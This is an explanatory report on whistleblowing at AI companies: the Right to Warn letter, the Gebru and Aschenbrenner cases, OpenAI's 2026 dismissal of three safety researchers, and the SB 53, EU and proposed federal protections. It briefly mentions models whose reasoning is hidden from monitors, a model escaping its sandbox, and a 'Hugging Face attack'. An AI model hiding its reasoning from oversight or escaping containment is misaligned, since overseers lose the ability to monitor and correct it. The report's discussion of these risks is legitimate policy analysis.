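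In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures the law allows. Senator Chuck Grassley later cited restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason to pass a federal law, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

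### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed by name, while six others stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

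1. The company won't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Current and former staff can report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff can also raise risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company won't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

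The fourth demand goes furthest. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. But an executive could reasonably object that it would be up to the employee to decide when the other channels had failed.

No leading company appears to have accepted all four demands. OpenAI had already met most of the first by changing its exit papers. Its anonymous hotline, which predates the letter, covers part of the second, but reports go to the company's own staff. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its past exit agreements had banned criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. It added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October.

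Companies can adopt the third demand in practice without signing anything. The Standard reported that on 11 September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he could say so. OpenAI dismissed him three weeks later.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Such disputes predate ChatGPT. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had made that decision and why, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group, criticising Google's record on diversity and urging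 colleagues to stop doing diversity paperwork because it changed nothing.

That December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said she had submitted it only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Her supporters at Google replied that reviewers often received papers with a day's notice.

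Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but he didn't concede that Google had dismissed her for her research.

Gebru and Google agree that she asked for permission to publish and for an explanation, that Google refused, and that her employment ended because of the argument that followed. They disagree about whether she resigned and whether Google applied its review rules fairly. Her case also shows that threatening to leave is risky, because an employer that would rather lose the employee than give in can treat the threat as a resignation.

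### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. By his account, executives who saw it mostly found it helpful. After what he describes as a major security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors. He says that leadership was unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

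OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissal followed an internal investigation, and that the company also fired Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from the same team to work on reasoning. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He also says the company told him it fired him, rather than giving him another warning, because of his earlier memo.

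OpenAI has denied this, saying that it appreciated the concerns he raised and that they did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's claim is specific enough that a record of the dismissal meeting or the written warning could support or refute it. Without those, the public has only his detailed account and a short denial. Izmailov's dismissal is explained a little better by an ordinary leak inquiry, since he isn't publicly known to have sent the directors a similar memo. But the company may have dismissed Aschenbrenner both for the memo and for sharing the document, which he accepts he did.

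If the warning happened as he describes, it matters even if the dismissal was justified. The directors are part of the company and supervise its executives. Colleagues who heard that he got into trouble for writing to the board would have learned to keep their concerns below board level, where the people they were complaining about could decide what the directors heard.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

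On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all pressed for more safety work. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on reading models' written reasoning to anticipate what they will do. Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies rule out such designs. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company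 secrets before sharing the proposal.

Meanwhile, METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, exchanged messages with Greenblatt on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, the company called the researchers to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

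OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a note, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found more than the researchers had disclosed, and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Pragya reports in Mint that the company described a pattern of misconduct. It said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

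The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself wasn't the problem.

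Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The company had reason to suspect a leak, and self-deleting messages make it impossible to check what someone shared. It had also tolerated weeks of sharp public criticism from these researchers. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed the July letter, so her signature alone can't explain why OpenAI picked her.

The researchers can point out that OpenAI withheld the details from the people it dismissed. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, but that doesn't justify keeping the details from those people. It may have had another reason, such as protecting an investigation or preparing for a lawsuit. Korbak also says that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley.

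None of this establishes retaliation. It would help to compare how OpenAI treated critics and other employees who did the same things. Suppose 40 employees had discussed work with outsiders on unapproved apps, and ten of them were known critics. If the company dismissed three of those ten and three of the other 30, critics would have been three times as likely to lose their jobs for the same conduct. OpenAI has the records needed for this comparison, but they aren't public.

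The same difficulty arose in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. A dismissal soon after an objection is a reason to investigate, but safety staff who object often will sometimes lose their jobs soon afterwards for unrelated reasons.

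The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees in October. They feared the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. They asked OpenAI to let in the outside evaluators it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz objected that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

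The firings can make staff more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). If she is right, the new evaluators could work inside OpenAI with access to its systems and still miss problems staff know about.

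Balesni first said OpenAI had fired him for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Later that month he said part of him hoped the firing was only the result of a badly run investigation by tired, paranoid people. By late November, no lawsuit or formal complaint by any of the three appears to have become public.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits poorly

American law usually protects private-sector employees only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many AI dangers don't involve breaking the law. An employee who warns that a model might escape its sandbox may not be protected, even if the risk is serious, because a weak sandbox isn't necessarily illegal.

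Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

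The Right to Warn signatories also complained that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Employees who ask for the largest changes are the least likely to be protected. An employee who reports that executives lied to investors about a safety test is alleging a familiar offence, but one who says the company should stop training better models until it understands them isn't alleging any offence.

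### Protection in California, the EU and a proposed federal act

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended whistleblower protections as a way to learn what AI developers don't publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes some. The EU extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act from 2 August 2026. In the US Congress, Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53 in several ways.

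| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | A breach of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
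| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate or fix it | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | The company, Congress or federal authorities |
| Remedy | A court order against the company, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 protects only a limited group of employees. Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't have qualified, because he trained models at Anthropic and wasn't on the safety staff. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack might not have expected that much harm, but could still have reported a breach of the law itself.

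The law makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 might have given the three OpenAI researchers some protection for what they told executives, if they reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic danger. But the law doesn't cover reports to a nonprofit such as METR, so it probably wouldn't have protected the conversations that OpenAI objected to.

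Safety staff can also use the law when they ask for resources. A request for 5% of the company's chips isn't by itself a protected report. But it might also count as a report of danger if the team explains in writing that without those chips it can't check whether a model would help someone cause mass deaths. Executives would then have to be more careful about punishing whoever sent it.

The EU rules protect more people, but they depend on a breach of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can break the law before anyone is harmed. Staff can also go public if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. This provision is the closest any of the three comes to meeting the fourth Right to Warn demand. If an employee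 shows that they made a report and then suffered for it, the employer must justify its actions. But these protections work through European countries' own laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to use them.

The federal bill would protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Staff would only need to reasonably believe what they reported, and companies couldn't force disputes into private arbitration. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) lists the remedy as reinstatement and double back pay. That is worth much more to a researcher than a court order alone, though equity may matter more to her than salary. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

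Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by November 2026. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither passes before this Congress ends in January, supporters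 will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets, including safety. If a company publishes a weakness in its sandboxes before fixing it, attackers can exploit it. Safety staff have often asked for more secrecy themselves. Aschenbrenner's memo was about stopping theft, and other OpenAI employees complained that too many people could see the company's code.

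A leak meant to expose a danger can also spread it, because a rival that learns a technique makes models more powerful may copy that technique regardless of how it affects the models' written reasoning. After The Information's story about Astra, Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Leaks can also reduce executives' trust in safety staff who never leaked anything. If executives think a safety researcher might pass designs to outsiders, they may stop inviting her to meetings about them. She would then find it harder to object to a dangerous design before the company has spent months on it.

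But the people a model might harm have no part in those meetings. Nobody at Hugging Face, for example, could have objected to the way OpenAI ran its tests. Secrecy protects executives from embarrassment as well as the public from attackers, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular rule serves. The lifelong ban on criticism is an exception, because OpenAI could protect its technical secrets without it.

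Secrecy is much easier to justify when it stops staff from publishing a model's design than when it stops them from telling a regulator or an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In October it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. That exception matters because the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about the architecture. METR can test how much of a finished model's reasoning is readable, but without those details it would have less chance to warn against a design before anyone trains it.

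OpenAI also ran a trial with evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share. Redactions may be necessary for security, but it would help if someone independent of the executives could check that the redactions removed secrets and not criticism.

Companies could also set rules in advance for how staff may talk to outsiders. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on this, which would take little effort to provide. The company could list the organisations staff may contact and the subjects they may discuss, and provide an encrypted channel that keeps a record for both sides. If it then dismissed someone for breaking the rules, colleagues could at least check the person's actions against them.
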